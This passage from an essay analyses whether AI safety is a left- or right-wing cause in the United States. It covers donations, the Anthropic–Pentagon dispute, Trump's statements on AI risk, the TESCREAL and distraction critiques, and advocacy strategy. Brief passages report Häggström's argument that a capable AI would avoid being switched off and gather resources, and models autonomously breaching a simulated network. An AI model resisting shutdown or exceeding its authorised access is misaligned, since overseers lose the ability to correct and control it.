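Donations lean the same way. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, traces $611 million in political giving to effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic, and calculates that 99.8% of it went to Democrats. That figure is a poor measure of money for AI safety because the group counts Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, the co-founders of LinkedIn and Netflix, among the funders, and both gave heavily to Democrats for reasons unrelated to AI. It also counts Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who said in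 2022 that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats, through channels that hid his name.

The group's figure for Dustin Moskovitz is harder to dismiss. By its count, the Facebook co-founder, who is the largest funder of work on existential risk, has given $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans. His foundation, then called Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving, told Roytburg that it supports "nonpartisan work" and that leaders of all political views recognise the risks. A foundation's grants can be nonpartisan even if its founder's campaign donations are not, but opponents have no reason to distinguish between the two.

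The pattern continued in the 2026 elections. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that Anthropic's employees gave most to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, the Democratic state legislators behind the AI safety laws of New York and California. The OpenAI employees who gave the most also backed Bores, according to Mission Local, although their company's president was trying to defeat him. Some of the organised money goes to Republicans. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action finances a Republican committee, Defending Our Values, as well as a Democratic one.

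### Biden's order and familiar remedies

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 made it easier to see AI safety as a Democratic programme. It required companies to report their most powerful models and the results of safety tests to the government. It also directed agencies to prevent discrimination by algorithms, protect workers and advance civil rights. Republicans could not accept the part about dangerous models without the rest, and their 2024 platform promised to repeal the order for imposing left-wing ideas on the technology. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

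Kamala Harris, then vice president, deliberately linked existential risk to present harms. Speaking in London in the week of the order, she asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. She wanted the government to take present harms as seriously as future ones, but her argument also gave conservatives reason to expect that an office created to prevent extinction would deal with discrimination too. Value the Markets' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* points out that Vance was referring to her London visit when he dismissed AI safety in Paris.

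Environmentalists have also long asked for the remedies proposed here, which include licences, audits, international agreements and a duty to prove safety in advance. People who dislike a remedy may come to doubt the danger. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from inside the movement, says that "regulate tech companies" sounds left-wing while "beat China" sounds right-wing. It warns that outsiders already see AI safety as "kind of left-coded".

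Leicht's explanation has less to do with ideas. He thinks effective altruists are among the most pro-technology and least left-wing of the tech right's opponents. Populists who want to protect jobs are far more hostile to AI, but they include powerful Republicans, and attacking them would start a fight within the party. No Republican politicians were effective altruists when Leicht wrote, so Sacks could attack effective altruists safely. If Leicht is right, the left-wing label partly reflects the movement's failure to enter the Republican Party, and it could weaken if some Republican politicians took up the cause.

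### "Woke AI" and the dispute with Anthropic

Officials used the label most freely during a contract dispute in early 2026. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department said it did not intend to do either, but it demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose and would not let a supplier set the terms.

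Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised in January that the department's AI "will not be woke". He said he wanted weapons, not "chatbots for an Ivy League faculty lounge". *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he later gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree to his demands. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline.

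On the Friday, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called the company "woke" and "leftwing", and *Pentagon declares Anthropic AI 'supply chain risk to national security'* (Combs, 2026) adds "radical left" and "left wing nut jobs". Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a category that normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries, and promised to find "a more patriotic service". His statement, reproduced in *Department of War*, also accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", a movement that most Americans had never heard of.

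Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) names surveillance and autonomous weapons as the only two exceptions the company had asked for, so the dispute was not about human extinction. Limits on domestic surveillance have supporters among libertarians and on the right, and the conservative National Review criticised the administration for going beyond cancelling the contract. The magazine also pointed out that the department's new agreement with OpenAI contained the same safeguards. Officials had called these terms left-wing when Anthropic asked for them but accepted them from OpenAI, which suggests that they objected to Anthropic and its defiance more than to the terms.

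Senator Chris Coons, a leading Democrat on defence spending, took Anthropic's side the same day in a statement from his office, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026). People who followed the news learned that Republicans opposed Anthropic and Democrats defended it.

The courts considered narrower questions. In the summer a federal judge in California found that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought officials could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work. A government of either party might share that concern about a supplier's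 reliability.

### Trump's changing statements on AI risk

As a candidate in 2024, Trump called AI "scary" and "dangerous", citing a faked video in which he appeared to endorse a product. As president, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI and campaigned against state regulation. On 14 September 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", a word he had long used about climate change (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*).

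Less than three weeks later, on 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

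So within about two months Trump went from denying the danger to saying that the government should manage it. Republican leaders are evidently not committed to calling AI risk a left-wing invention. Trump's policy changed much less than his language. In November he still opposed strong regulation and judged safeguards by their effect on the race with China. He also put the head of the intelligence services in charge of the new task force, which suggests that Republicans may find the danger easier to accept as a matter of national security than as a reason to regulate business.

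### Conservative arguments for AI safeguards

Some conservatives reject the left-wing label. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who describes himself as a conservative, agrees with Sacks that most AI safety advocates lean left, and thinks they have neglected their natural allies. In September 2025 he addressed the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, a gathering of about 1,200 people where several senior administration officials also spoke.

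Miller told them that superintelligent AI could exterminate humanity. He had found that many listeners are unmoved by extinction, so he spent most of his time on what would happen if people survived. He argued that machines would take every job and leave every family dependent on welfare. They would also offer companions so attractive that young people would not marry, and teach children the values of secular Californians. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate, and called superintelligence a false god.

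He also had an answer about China. In an ordinary arms race, each side gains by building the weapon whatever the other does, so promises to stop are hard to keep. Miller thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, so the country that built one would lose along with everyone else, and neither side would have a reason to cheat on an agreement to stop. The argument works only if both governments share his belief. If Chinese leaders thought they could control such a system, they would be tempted to build it in secret. Miller proposes a worldwide ban with strict enforcement, which is close to what Thiel fears most.

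When Republicans in Congress tried to suspend state AI laws in 2025, opponents included the populists Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* places them in a "rare alliance" with union leaders, religious conservatives and left-wing senators such as Bernie Sanders. Greene objected that the measure violated states' rights. Bannon sees AI as a project of technology billionaires who care little for American workers and want to transform human nature. His programme *War Room* has also aired warnings of extinction, including an interview with Nate Soares, a close colleague of Yudkowsky.

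Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, is mainly concerned with workers. He spoke about unemployment at the same conference as Miller, and has proposed federal safety rules for advanced AI with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, defends the right of states to regulate AI. He called a federal ban on state AI laws a subsidy to large technology companies, and argued that it would stop states from protecting children and limiting data centres' use of power and water. He also said that it would prevent states from fighting online censorship, which Andreessen and Vance fear regulation will bring.

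Leicht doubts that this support would last. Senators risk little by proposing strict bills that have no prospect of passing, and he suspects that populists in power would protect jobs without doing much about the most dangerous systems. He has a point, since a politician can want to keep chatbots away from children without caring about extinction. Many conservative concerns, like those of AI ethics, are about harms that AI already causes, though conservatives focus on different harms.

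The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research organisation, opposed a federal measure to suspend state AI laws, largely because of what chatbots might do to children and family life. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Transformer that her legislature had just passed a law to protect children from AI. The federal measure would have undone it, and Texas legislators would not meet again for two years.

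Religious conservatives come closer to sharing the fear of losing control of AI. Miller's talk of a false god drew on the belief, held by many of them, that people should not try to create a being above themselves. In 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump in support of AI tools that could cure diseases, but asked him not to allow autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control.

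## The case that existential risk is a cause of the right and of billionaires

Many critics on the left think warnings about extinction serve rich technologists, several of whom support the political right. The dispute became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter. The letter urged AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who study bias and exploitation in AI objected that the signatories were worrying about speculative dangers while the industry was already hurting people.

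### Distraction, publicity and future people

AI companies would have to spend money now to remove bias from hiring software or pay data workers properly, but they can warn about a future superintelligence at almost no cost. A writer for The Wire Science asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", meaning why the people who profit from AI are raising the alarm about it, and suggested that a hypothetical threat requires less sacrifice from them than AI's present harms do.

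The warnings may even be good for business. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, explain that a product that might end the world sounds powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. Executives who announce the danger become the experts regulators consult, and rules written for future systems leave present ones alone. These benefits are real, but they don't make the warnings false. Andreessen's manifesto also shows that not everyone in the industry acts as if fear were profitable.

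Critics also distrust longtermism. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes it as giving the chance of extinction more weight than present improvements such as a new hospital. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argues that people who care most about the trillions not yet born might justify almost any harm to those alive today.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that climate policy also imposes costs on living people to benefit people not yet born. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who expects AI to threaten humanity within 30 years will worry about it whatever they think of longtermism. Torres's objection also doesn't apply to arguments like Shulman and Thornley's, which don't depend on future generations. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström,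 who favours AI safety, recommends using that kind of argument in public debate (Häggström, 2024).

### The TESCREAL argument

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias, made the most ambitious version of the left's case in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). At an event Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they said they made an acronym from the names of seven movements because influential people in AI belonged to so many overlapping ones that listing them all became unmanageable.

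| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically |
| Extropianism | An organised form of transhumanism from the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon far surpass human intelligence |
| Cosmism | Humanity's descendants should settle space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better |
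| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important in ethics |

Their main example is Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement and helped found longtermism. His Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the historical argument, which leads from eugenics to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task. Francis Galton and the eugenicists who followed him wanted to improve the population by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. Some twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, proposing to go beyond the human species altogether. Genetic engineering later made it conceivable to redesign people within a single generation.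 Gebru and Torres see the attempt to build a superintelligent machine as the latest form of this desire to create a superior being. They argue that the movements also retain the old prejudices, citing their preoccupation with IQ and their support for the work of Charles Murray, whom Gebru and Torres consider a racist.

The origins of an idea are weak evidence about its present purpose. Galton also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in algorithms. To show that eugenics still shapes work on existential risk, Gebru and Torres would need to find something in that work that makes sense only on eugenic or transhumanist assumptions. Their one good example is Bostrom's early definition of existential risk, which drew on transhumanism, so that failing to reach a posthuman future could itself count as a catastrophe. But like Cremer and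 Kemp's objection, this example doesn't weaken the case for preventing everyone's death.

Gebru has sometimes argued from association alone. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes her claim that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had "FULLY" aligned himself with the bundle. Her evidence was that he had written about "rogue AI" and cited people such as Bostrom. Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting short a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, who had called the replacement of humans by AI a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. They left out his next 14 words, in which he said those harms were happening now and people needed to confront them urgently.

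Brennan finds the acronym TESCREAL useful for describing what people in Silicon Valley take for granted, much as "liberal democracy" describes what Republicans and Democrats have in common. Andreessen and Yudkowsky both expect AI to transform the world and hope that humanity's descendants will spread through space. Gebru and Torres infer that the two men belong to one movement. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's view that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. But Andreessen wants companies to build powerful AI quickly, while Yudkowsky wants governments to ban it, and that difference matters more for deciding on a law than their hopes for the distant future.

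Gebru and Torres are more convincing on engineering. A company that wants its machine to do everything cannot say exactly what the machine is for, so nobody can design tests to show when it is safe to use. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with a defined purpose instead. This argument doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, and many people who fear extinction could accept it.

### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

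Bristow and colleagues describe two stereotypes. In one, the AI ethicist cares about inequality, blames social structures and thinks recent excitement about AI is hype. In the other, the AI safety researcher fears extinction, sees the problem as technical and believes the hype. Bristow and colleagues call this division a "false binary" because many people fit neither stereotype and the two groups agree on a lot. Both groups think that technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies.

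The two groups still disagree about the danger and about moral priorities. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build AI they cannot control, while ethicists consider this extremely unlikely for the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to seek the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future people, while ethicists put the worst-off first. These differences don't make either group's view of the danger more left-wing than the other's. Bristow and colleagues found people on both the left and the right who took uncontrollable AI seriously, and others on both sides who didn't.

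Each group has reasons to suspect the other of helping the industry. Ethicists have seen companies penalise people for raising present harms and then spend money on safety. They also complain that talk of superintelligence helps companies recruit. Safety researchers can reply that anyone who dismisses the danger helps companies continue as they are. In a public debate in June 2023, for example, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued alongside the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who called existential risk "just science fiction". Both suspicions rest on who benefits from an argument, which is a poor guide to whether the person making it is sincere or right.

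Häggström expected the safety side and the ethicists to tell each other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the ethicists. He speculates that people who see politics as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups have trouble with a danger that would kill everyone. He sympathises with the safety side, and his explanation does not account for the socialists who fear extinction. The ethicists' complaint also deserves an answer on its merits, because attention and money may be limited.

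### Experiments on the distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings about extinction affect concern about bias. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI, more concern about extinction would mean less concern about bias. But the warnings could also increase concern about both by making people more worried about AI in general.

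The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers balanced the samples for ideology and gender and assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate harms and one on its benefits. The control group read none. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

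The table compares people who read about extinction with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
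|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
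| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one of the seven ratings fell, by less than half a point on a ten-point scale, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. It didn't recur in the larger third experiment, though that experiment had no British participants. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

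Five headlines are a poor substitute for years of news coverage, and the questions let participants rate every danger highly instead of choosing between them. Ethicists worry about regulators, universities and donors as well as public opinion, and a regulator with ten staff has to choose which dangers to work on. Häggström cites a study by Grunewald which found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in 2023, after the open letter and other warnings had made extinction a major news story. ChatGPT's popularity alone could have caused that rise, so the study cannot show that the warnings helped, but it gives no sign that they did harm.

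If anything, advocates of AI safety have more reason to worry about losing the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, but that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### The view that AI is overhyped

Some critics on the left think AI is too limited to be so dangerous. The journalist Dan Kagan-Kans collected examples in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026. The writer Cory Doctorow called AI "just a word guessing program", and The New York Review of Books said that chatbots "regurgitate and rearrange" existing writing. In autumn 2025 the literary magazine n+1 predicted that AI's rapid improvement would stall.

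Much of this comes from the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote with Gebru and others a 2021 paper that compared language models to parrots. Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn its meaning. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she denies that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies.

Sceptics had reasons for distrust. Technology investors had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, and AI executives kept building products that they said might destroy the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Kagan-Kans that the scholars most optimistic about AI had tended to leave universities for companies, so people who listened mainly to academics heard mostly from doubters.

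By late 2026 the claim that AI only rearranges existing text was no longer tenable. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in theoretical computer science. According to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse", Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction. AI's limits are also no longer much reason to think it is safe. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, though nobody was actively defending the network.

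No achievement could refute Bender's thesis about meaning, because it is a claim about what is possible in principle. But a program can shut down a hospital's computers whether or not it understands what a hospital is. The better remaining argument for doubt is that an AI could do damage without escaping human control. The Wire Science's writer saw no obvious path from current models to an AI with hostile intentions. Häggström thinks hostility is unnecessary, since a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. AI's success at mathematics and hacking doesn't settle that disagreement.

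The sceptics' economic claims should also be judged separately. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) explains Doctorow's idea of a "reverse centaur", a person who serves a machine instead of being served by one, such as a driver whose work an algorithm directs. A company can save money by replacing good work with bad, so sceptics can consistently say that AI doesn't work and that bosses will use it to replace people, though Kagan-Kans finds this contradictory. Doctorow may also be right that investors have paid too much for AI. But a financial crash would not make the technology disappear, as *Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety* points out, any more than the dot-com crash ended the internet.

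Kagan-Kans compares the sceptics with conservatives who argued that carbon dioxide could not warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. The comparison suggests that either side can dismiss a danger it finds politically awkward. His evidence is mostly quotations from magazines and well-known writers, though, and he acknowledges that left-of-centre politicians take AI more seriously. Some progressives agree with him. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, fears that the left could lose the political battle over AI unless it settles on a clear position.

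### The view that AI is dangerous because of who controls it

Other people on the left believe the warnings about AI and blame the companies' owners. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this argument in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, in an article he later shared as *My Cover Story in Jacobin*. He describes obedient AGI as the worker capitalists dream of, because it would need no wages and could never join a union. A company that owned it would have strong reasons to keep building it despite the danger. Lovely thinks the dispute between advocates of AI ethics and AI safety obscures a more important one, between people who want AI to be profitable and people who want it to be humane.

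One objection is that the Soviet Union had no shareholders and still built nuclear and biological weapons. Lovely accepts that a socialist government might also feel pressure to build AGI, but he argues that companies have more reason to take the risk, because they keep the profits while the public bears most of the danger, whereas a government also has to worry about unrest and its own popularity. His argument supports public control of AI, but it doesn't show that public control would be enough.

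Lovely believed in the danger and so supported safety laws that a sceptic might consider pointless. When California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, Lovely blamed pressure from the technology industry. Bernie Sanders has likewise combined warnings about AI with his campaign against new data centres. In AlgorithmWatch's *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, a representative of Germany's left-wing party Die Linke said that any left-wing vision of AI must start by recognising the industry as a financial enterprise.

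Jacobin has published both views. It printed Lovely's warning about extinction and interviewed Torres about TESCREAL on its podcast. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Jacobin's review of Lovely's later book, observes that most arguments about AI do not follow the usual political divisions.

### Opposite accusations against the same people

Critics on the left and right often attack the same targets. In 2025 Torres wrote in Truthdig that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares were hiding a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind concern about safety, which is almost the opposite of Thiel's charge.

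| Target | Accusation from the right | Accusation from the left |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Thiel: an enemy of science and "legionnaire" of the Antichrist | Torres: a transhumanist who uses safety as cover |
| Nick Bostrom | Thiel: another "legionnaire" | Torres: a "neo-eugenicist" |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Bull Moose Project: a major funder of Democrats | Gebru and Torres: one of the billionaires behind the pursuit of AGI |
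| Anthropic | Trump: "radical left" | Gebru: a leader of the AI race, built with effective altruists' money |

Most of these accusations are compatible, because conservatives notice effective altruists' Democratic donations and support for regulation, while socialists notice their billionaire donors and their hopes of transforming human life. There is therefore some truth in calling existential risk a billionaires' cause, but much less in calling it a right-wing one, since few effective altruists place themselves on the right. Thiel and Andreessen, two of the right-wing billionaires on Gebru and Torres's list, now attack the people who warn about extinction.

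The two sides share an argument. Sacks suspects large companies of regulatory capture, and Bristow and colleagues report that AI ethicists do too. Both also use "effective altruist" as a label for opponents. Hegseth used it against Anthropic, and *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, a reply to Kagan-Kans, introduces Transformer as an "effective altruist" newsletter.

People can attach such labels without looking at what anyone proposes. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants. Häggström considers ethicists and safety researchers natural allies against accelerationists, who want to speed AI up, but he notes that commentators have also paired each group with the accelerationists. Since all three pairings seem plausible to somebody, a belief about AI's danger does not by itself put a person on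 the left or the right. Much depends on who funds them and which politicians attack them.

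## Whether advocates should court both parties or choose one

Advocates of AI safeguards cannot stop politicians from attacking them, but they can choose how to deal with the parties. Some would keep the subject among experts and officials and out of elections. Others campaign openly and support candidates from both parties. A growing number want one party, in practice the Democrats, to campaign on the issue. Nearly all of this debate is about AI in the United States, though much of the reasoning would apply to any danger that needs new laws.

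### Keeping the issue technical

Some effective altruists defend the quiet approach with a theory from political science. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why American policy on most subjects barely changes for years and then changes suddenly. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. Most of the time, a small group of agencies, congressional committees and interest groups runs each area of policy. They discuss it in technical terms and adjust the rules gradually. Occasionally a disaster, a social movement or a new way of describing the subject in the press draws in party leaders and the public. The small group then loses control, and politicians may make drastic changes for ideological reasons.

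Gun control seems to fit this pattern. Until the late 1970s, officials and experts treated guns mainly as a matter of crime and public safety. In 1977, members who wanted to fight gun laws took over the National Rifle Association at a convention in Cincinnati. The association had focused on hunting, conservation and marksmanship, but it then made the right to bear arms its main cause, and guns became a question of party and identity. Some states now let people carry guns without a permit, while others have expanded background checks and let courts take guns from people they judge dangerous.

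If AI followed the same course, a party that opposed regulation on principle might remove every safeguard once in power. But even on guns, most supporters of both parties still want to stop people under domestic violence restraining orders from buying them. The harm from politicisation therefore depends on how much regulation AI needs. A few widely accepted rules might survive partisan conflict, but a worldwide halt to development probably wouldn't.

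Supporters of the quiet approach would ask AI companies to share their incidents in confidence, as pilots do with near misses. They would bring experts and ordinary citizens together to discuss difficult questions before the parties take positions. Democrats and Republicans would sign the same statements, so that the cause was not identified with either party. Advocates would neither join nor attack the field of AI ethics, because conservatives associate it with the left.

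However, the theory doesn't show that quiet politics is safer. Nuclear power is one of Baumgartner and Jones's main examples. Officials and companies eager to promote it controlled nuclear policy for about two decades, and stricter regulation came after critics took the dispute to a wider public. Keeping AI policy within a small group would help safety only if the right people were in the group, and AI companies can afford more lobbyists than their critics.

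AI safety advocates worked mostly in private for years. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a call to recruit ordinary people, explains that they feared publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence. The fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the danger helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Leicht told the magazine that the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, replied that Congress will deal with AI anyway and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law.

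Biden's executive order on AI shows that expert drafting gives a policy little protection. A former White House adviser who helped develop it writes in The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats* that the staff had a policy project but no political one. Few Americans knew enough about AI in 2023 to demand the rules, so few objected when Trump revoked them less than fifteen months later. Other advocates think the mistake was going ahead before any Republicans had publicly endorsed the proposals. The order had little public demand or Republican support, either of which would have made it harder to cancel.

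*politics is an ea blindspot* argues that effective altruists who avoid discussing parties in public leave important research undone and end up with a poor understanding of the American government, on which most of their plans depend.

By November 2026, candidates across the country were campaigning on AI, so it was too late to keep the whole subject out of elections. Working quietly may still suit dangers that few voters think about, such as supervolcanoes.

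### Working openly with both parties

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that advocates can't stay out of politics, because anyone who asks governments to restrict exports, make the world's richest companies liable for harm and sign treaties with rivals is already in it. The essay distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, which the goal requires, from "hobby" politics, which it doesn't. Rules on the computing power that companies use to train AI are load-bearing. Opinions about immigration, the Middle East or housing in San Francisco are hobby politics, and each one alienates some people who might have helped.

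The essay illustrates this with an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and raises money to deflect it, but between appearances she posts constantly about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, her audience will begin to wonder whether she believes in the asteroid, and will come to think of it as one more political cause.

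Discipline matters because support from both parties is unstable. Once an issue starts to turn partisan, it tends to become more so. Companies that would lose money from regulation have good reason to start that shift, since a bill that only one party supports usually stalls. The essay cites climate change as a cause with universal appeal that became partisan anyway. It recommends constant effort to find champions in both parties and to give each party its own reasons to care.

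The distinction between load-bearing and hobby politics is clear for the Middle East but much less clear for jobs, child safety and data centres. Laws on these subjects would do little to stop an AI system from escaping human control, yet these issues attract most of the movement's potential allies. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Leicht worries that a popular movement trying to address everyone's concerns will end up dropping extinction, and that demands that rally a crowd, such as a ban on new data centres, may not make good policy. Sherman can reply that few people will join a movement that campaigns only about the risk of extinction.

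The Public First network puts the two-party approach into practice. It has one super PAC for Republicans, another for Democrats and a third for both, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that the network wants AI policy to be a standard campaign topic. Its co-founder Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, has promised that no politician who backs safeguards will "stand alone". That promise matters most to Republicans, who risk angering a president who opposes strong regulation as well as being attacked by the industry's super PACs.

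Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sums up the network's belief as "both parties have to own the issue". Staying balanced between them is hard. In November the network's Democratic candidates won and most of its Republicans lost, so it gained far more allies among Democrats than among Republicans. McHugh, in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president*, reports that Carson himself may run. If he sought the Democratic nomination, Republicans would find it harder to see the network as neutral, even though it spent millions of dollars on their candidates.

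Political spending can also harm the cause it is meant to help. In *the flood*, Leicht thinks donors could steer debates in Congress away from party conflict, but only if they reach candidates across the political spectrum. Narrow, conspicuous spending provokes opposition. Heavy spending by the industry had already led some candidates to avoid mentioning AI.

Working with both parties doesn't require every advocate to appeal to both. In *the current ai strategic landscape*, a veteran of campaigns for economic equality and lower emissions expects AI to become a left-right issue and wants to prevent that. The writer has no interest in pretending to be a conservative, however, and would have people on the left and right each campaign in their own way. This avoids insincerity, but conservatives may also hear the left-wing campaign and judge the cause by it.

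### Making safeguards a Democratic cause

Other advocates welcome party conflict. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that bystanders often decide a fight by joining in, so the side losing in private should make the fight public. Critics of the AI industry are in that position. Common Dreams' *Big AI is Blitzing Washington* says technology companies hired 234 lobbyists for AI policy in six months of 2026, and calls on Democrats to "own this issue".

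Party conflict gets more people involved in an issue because they pay attention when politicians they follow argue about it. It also gives voters a choice. If every candidate promises sensible rules, voters who care about AI can't vote for stricter ones. A party that wins a majority after promising safeguards also has both the votes and a reason to deliver them.

In an exchange from April 2026, Yudkowsky (2026) argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a ban on superintelligence would have to apply in every country. Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, asked how such a law could come about without a political movement behind it. He pointed out that most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it is still illegal under federal law. More Americans have favoured than opposed ending the embargo on Cuba since 1999, but it remains in force. Regulators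 banned a common form of asbestos only in 2024, long after scientists had shown that it causes cancer. Kuperman concluded that Congress often ignores popular policies unless its members fear losing their seats.

His examples are better evidence for electoral pressure than for relying on one party. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2021 and 2022 but didn't legalise marijuana.

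Kuperman wants advocates to replace politicians as well as persuade them, and he hopes that Dustin Moskovitz will run for president. One reader objected with a hypothetical case in which lobbying would give whichever ordinary candidate wins a 10% chance of accepting a treaty, while a committed outsider would certainly accept it but have a 1% chance of winning. Lobbying would then be ten times as likely to succeed. Kuperman replied that advocates can do both, and that politicians won't listen to lobbying until they see that voters care.

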